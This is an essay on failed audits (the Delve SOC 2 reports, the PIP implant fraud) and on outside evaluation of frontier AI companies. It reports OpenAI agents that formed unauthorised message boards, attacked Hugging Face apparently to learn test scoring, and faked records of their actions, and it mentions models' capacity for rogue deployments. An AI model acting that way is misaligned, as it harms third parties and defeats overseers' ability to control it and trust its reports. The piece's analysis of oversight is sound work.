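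The AICPA has also changed how accountants check each other. In its peer review programme, another accountant reviews each enrolled firm's audit work every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Reviewers read a selection of files, and a report copied from a template can look sound by itself. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes new guidance from May, under which one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly fast audits, are advised to compare about five files from different partners. Identical tests and risk assessments that ignore each client's circumstances count as a failure to meet professional standards.

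That is a good, inexpensive remedy for this particular fault, but it works only on firms enrolled in the programme, and a firm could evade it by varying the wording. Journal of Accountancy also reports that the institute has separately proposed updates to the criteria behind SOC 2 reports, but better criteria won't help if the auditor doesn't test against them.

### A broker with hundreds of clients

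If the accusations are true, the failure was in the auditing. Even drafts written entirely by Delve would have done little harm if an independent accountant had then asked each client for proof that its board had met.

DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, and that one of its own members was quoted under $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together. Such a fee would pay for very little testing. An audit firm with many clients is still open to pressure if a single vendor sends them all, because it could lose them all at once. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants about the ethical risks of depending financially on a vendor and of contract terms that let the vendor control the timing of the work or the auditor's access to evidence.

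Several groups could have noticed the problem. The clients knew how little they had done. The audit firms, if they signed hundreds of identical reports, could have compared them. Customers could also find out by asking for the evidence behind a report. DeepDelver says its own company lost deals when customers asked to see a security test that the company had never carried out. But customers seldom see more than one such report, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and go only to specified readers. Outsiders were able to see the pattern when someone left the spreadsheet accessible to them.

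### The implants and the certifier

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in France in 1991. Its technical file listed a medical-grade gel from the American company NuSil as the filling for its implants. From about 2001, PIP filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. The implants ruptured more often than other makes, although in 2014 an EU scientific committee found no convincing evidence that they caused more serious illness. About 30,000 women in France had them, and several hundred thousand worldwide.

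TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system since the late 1990s. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design in 2004, based on a file that described the NuSil gel. It was judging documents the manufacturer had written, as were the notified bodies that reporters later approached with a fictitious hip implant.

The EU directive in force at the time required the certifier to examine the quality system and the design file and to visit the factory periodically. It allowed but did not require unannounced visits and product tests. TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008 and announced every visit. It never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Mas told the police that he had ordered his staff to hide the home-made gel from TÜV's auditors, and the advance notice gave them time.

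An auditor might have caught him by checking the purchase records. A factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, with 300 grams of gel in each, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If three-quarters of the implants contain something else, the invoices for the approved gel will add up to only about 7.5 tonnes. Simple arithmetic would reveal the gap, unless the company had also forged the invoices.

The US Food and Drug Administration also inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a public warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. The letter concerned saline implants, so it was not evidence of the later gel fraud, but it was a reason to look harder at the company.

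The French medical products agency uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when its inspectors went to the factory after surgeons reported a growing number of ruptures and found evidence of the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation that month. The agency had been slow to act, since some surgeons had been complaining for about two years. In 2013, a criminal court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

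### Can a patient sue the certifier?

Because PIP was insolvent, injured women sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

The EU Court of Justice answered the German courts' questions about Schmitt's case in February 2017. It held that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent one must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.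 In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and returned the case to a lower court.

French courts issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable and awarded women provisional payments of €3,000 each. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015 because it thought TÜV had met its obligations. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent and owed compensation to many of the women. Whether TÜV followed its rules is therefore in dispute, even though the German and French judges were looking at the same eight visits.

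Customers who relied on a worthless SOC 2 report would face different obstacles, because American courts have long hesitated to let third parties sue an auditor for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover for negligence in a set of audited accounts, because one mistake could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. The court did allow a claim for fraud, which could include signing an opinion without believing it. Many other states let a limited group sue for negligence if the auditor knew they would rely on the report. SOC 2 reports specify the kinds of readers they are for, which may help a customer in those states. In nearly every state, an auditor who signed without testing anything would be open to a claim, but the customer would have to prove it and could collect only if the firm had money to pay.

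### An audit nobody did and an audit that missed the fraud

The two cases call for different remedies. If DeepDelver is right, the audits of Delve's clients were largely fictional. More honest auditors, or a second firm that repeated some of the tests, would have stopped this. Requiring more tests would not have helped, because anyone inventing results could have invented those too.

PIP deceived the auditors who visited it, so the auditors' honesty was not enough. They also needed to arrive unannounced and look beyond the quality manual. The Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits and, where appropriate, to check that a manufacturer of the highest-risk devices has bought enough of the approved material for the number of devices it has produced. A determined fraudster could still keep a second set of invoices, but would have to deceive more people.

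These two cases don't show how often certification fails, because nobody knows how many similar frauds were never exposed. Two known frauds among an industry's certified companies could mean a total of two if every fraud is exposed, or 20 if only one in ten is. Hindsight also makes the clues seem more obvious than they were. Many honest manufacturers have received warning letters, and many honest auditors use templates. To learn whether a gap in the gel invoices is a reliable sign of fraud, someone would have to check the invoices of companies that nobody suspects.

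We can learn more from these cases about why the auditors didn't raise the alarm. People inside knew of the problems or had good reason to suspect them, but PIP's staff depended on the company for their jobs, and Delve's clients needed the reports to win contracts. The auditors mostly saw what the auditee chose to show them. A surgeon with one ruptured implant might blame bad luck, and a customer with one SOC 2 report had nothing to compare it with. The French agency, however, could see reports from many surgeons, and the leak let DeepDelver compare hundreds of audits.

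Regulators can make such comparisons without waiting for a leak. Illinois officials, for example, could check whether any two of the audit reports they will receive on frontier developers contain the same paragraphs.

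## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The law at least entitled TÜV to enter PIP's factory, whereas outside evaluators have so far entered frontier AI companies by invitation. The company that invites them has largely decided what they may see and publish. METR described such terms in unusual detail for two investigations in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

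| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agents do, and why? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI? |
| People and time | Three people, six days on site | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 of their messages and files | A private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
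| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Developer's control over the text | Could redact anything non-public | Could redact anything non-public |

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them set up or joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale in the cases METR saw.

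OpenAI chose the period for METR to investigate, and the two agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published before the investigation, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used such message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after the period ended. METR's report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in those few days, but it can't show whether OpenAI had the problem under control.

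METR had the messages and transcripts themselves, which supported OpenAI's account of when the agents lost access to Hugging Face. On other points it had to take OpenAI's word. For example, OpenAI said it had started the period on 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and checking this was outside METR's remit. METR also couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

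Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied its own GPT-5.6 Sol for this, a model it had also used in the ExploitGym runs. When METR used the model to search for faked records, the model missed some, including those of the agent that had started the main message board. An auditor who relies on the audited company's model to read the evidence should at least repeat part of the work with a competitor's model.

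OpenAI had planned for METR to spend two days on site. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its early drafts, OpenAI, to its credit, invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR verified that this set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have published conclusions based on a much smaller part of the record.

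### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR studied the pace of model improvement rather than an incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

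The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

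METR did its own analysis, but it relied on Anthropic for the internal figures on computing, headcount and AI use, and on what employees chose to say in interviews. No outsider can remeasure these things the way the engineers in Gujarat could remeasure smoke.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

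*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which was less definite than the public one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate but leave quite different impressions, and an outsider could only have discovered this by reading both versions.

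METR (2026) had been harsher about Anthropic's earlier February report, judging in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic then gave METR more access, so at least one unfavorable review didn't end the relationship.

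### What readers were not allowed to see

METR was free to state its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

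Disclosing redactions is much better than making them silently, because readers then know how much they have to take on trust. But readers most need to see evidence for themselves when it is ambiguous, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

The redactions in Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 had mattered less. In March, METR (2026) found five and judged that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them. The redactions may have mattered less because a reader can follow an argument about sabotage without knowing how much computing power the company has, whereas an estimate of research speed depends on such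 figures.

At OpenAI, redaction mostly removed detail. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support.

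| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
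| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at OpenAI fits AAL-1, since it concerned one incident and OpenAI provided nearly all the data. The work at Anthropic is harder to classify. Its access to private documents and staff resembles AAL-2, but its scope arguably fits AAL-1, since it addressed one kind of risk and left out most of the company's safety practices.

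Neither comes near AAL-4. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The longer visits of 2026 don't rule out deception, but they make it more laborious, because a company would have to keep its account consistent across more documents and employees.

### What developers want from outsiders

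Developers describe a more modest role for outsiders, which the Frontier Model Forum divides into three functions. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. They can test how robust a safety claim is with their own methods, including attacks. Or they can supply skills the developer's team lacks, as the biologists hired to probe Claude Mythos 5.1 did. By this classification, METR's review of the risk report is confirmation, while its estimate of research speed is closer to a robustness check.

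The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety work. Its reasons are sensible: employees know their own systems best, repeating every test is expensive, and full instructions for repeating the tests may give away secrets. Brundage and colleagues don't want to replace internal work either, but they disagree with the Forum about who should control the assessments. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and widen the scope in response to what they find.

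The Forum suggests that a model far from any dangerous threshold may need only targeted confirmation. But the developer usually decides how far away the model is. If it underestimates the model, it will also order a check too light to find the mistake. Anthropic's August report shows that a developer and an outsider can look at the same data and disagree about whether a model may have crossed a threshold.

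### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and announced that his company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These "embedded" evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's.

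Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedded evaluators. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. By then, a dangerous model may have been at work inside the company for months. Testing the finished model also misses weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

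The Hugging Face incident supports the first point. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. METR's earlier study of four developers raised a similar concern, concluding that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Apollo's argument is sound, though Apollo benefits if developers accept it, because it sells evaluations and wants to be an embedded evaluator.

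Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

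Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require some redactions in what METR publishes. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes emphasised the redactions. Anthropic gives two grounds for keeping information from the public, which are that it could help malicious actors or that it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

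The first ground is narrow and easy to defend. The second could cover most of what an evaluator needs to cite about how fast AI is advancing, and METR's November report shows the effect. Most of the work for that report predates the October announcement, so later reports will be a fairer test of the new arrangement. Developers do have some reason to be careful about what they share outside the company. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

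### OpenAI's more limited version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its project. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

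Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

An advantage of this design is that evidence could disprove each claim. A single transcript could disprove the third, for example, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague to refute.

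OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversations with it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

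The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that would embarrass it most, such as an engineer's account of a manager ignoring a warning. A refusal to attest would be informative only if OpenAI rarely refuses.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a firm that mainly reports to its client's researchers gives the public little assurance.

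Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A contract can fairly easily provide for access and resources, but influence is harder to secure because developers are unlikely to let a contractor stop a release. A government could give evaluators that power. Companies have promised in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but the accord does not give evaluators a veto. Nor does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), requires signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time.

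### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

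The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share more than company policy allows, particularly if the policy is vague. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge the case.

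Whoever is right, an engineer at OpenAI now has a reason to keep quiet around evaluators, who learn where to look partly from employees who volunteer a worry. The evaluators' report won't include worries that nobody told them about. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing that staff may tell embedded evaluators anything within the agreed scope, and by leaving the evaluators responsible for what they publish.

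### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing developers' money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took money from OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's support until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known that OpenAI was funding it.

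OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement earlier. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. In April 2025, it tested the public version of o3 itself and got about 10%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, and the higher score in OpenAI's own test could have other causes, since OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems.

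Epoch AI's main remedy was to withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. If a model scored much higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, that would suggest cheating, but the method needs a fairly large set of problems with withheld solutions. With 50 such problems, a model whose true score is 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on them, so only gross cheating would stand out.

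The secrecy was the most damaging mistake. A benchmark paid for by a developer can still be useful if everyone knows who paid and who has seen the answers.

### Conflicts without a fee

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a difficult case because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so a damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, in a proposal for federal rules, suggested a rating and assignment system to prevent companies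 from picking the most lenient evaluators. Anthropic also suggested that evaluators should have no financial ties to the developer, a condition Accenture might have trouble meeting.

A researcher who leaves a developer for an evaluator may keep shares in the developer. If the shares are worth $2 million and a damning report would cut their value by 5%, publishing it would cost the researcher $100,000. A ban on equity should therefore cover the organisation, each person on the team, and their households.

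People also move from outside evaluators to AI developers. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute. Such moves spread knowledge of how to run good evaluations, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it.

Family ties are harder to write rules for. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That timing answers the charge that METR sent a board member's wife to investigate the company, but it doesn't show whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment. It would have been better to disclose the connection promptly in the report than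 in a reply to a journalist.

For METR, continued access probably matters more than any of these ties. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could have paid for the $400,000 of model use at OpenAI, but it could not have bought the transcripts. METR admits in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

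The admission is unusually candid, and it describes the same pressure that DeAngelo found in accounting, except that evaluators risk losing access rather than fees. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board don't face this pressure, because an airline can't exclude the board from its next crash investigation. AI evaluators will face less of it once the law requires developers to give an outside evaluator access, provided that developers can't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

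### The charge of a shared outlook

Critics have also singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their links to effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Some White House officials and AI executives instead complain that the existing groups are too close to the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do.

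The two complaints imply opposite errors, since an evaluator who is too friendly with developers would understate the danger and one who expects a catastrophe would overstate it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed. These verdicts don't fit either pattern neatly, so they are mild evidence against both complaints, though they come from a handful of reports.

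A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. METR and Apollo mostly study whether AI could escape human control. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models introduce weaknesses into software or how much their answers vary with the wording of a request. His firm sells evaluations, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but they are real and affect more customers today than a rogue deployment does.

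Replacing the evaluators with people from outside the movement would mean relying more on consultancies and contractors, which often have commercial ties to developers or their customers. It would be more useful to have a second evaluator with different ties read the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. Anthropic could try this now, since Accenture and METR both have people working with it.
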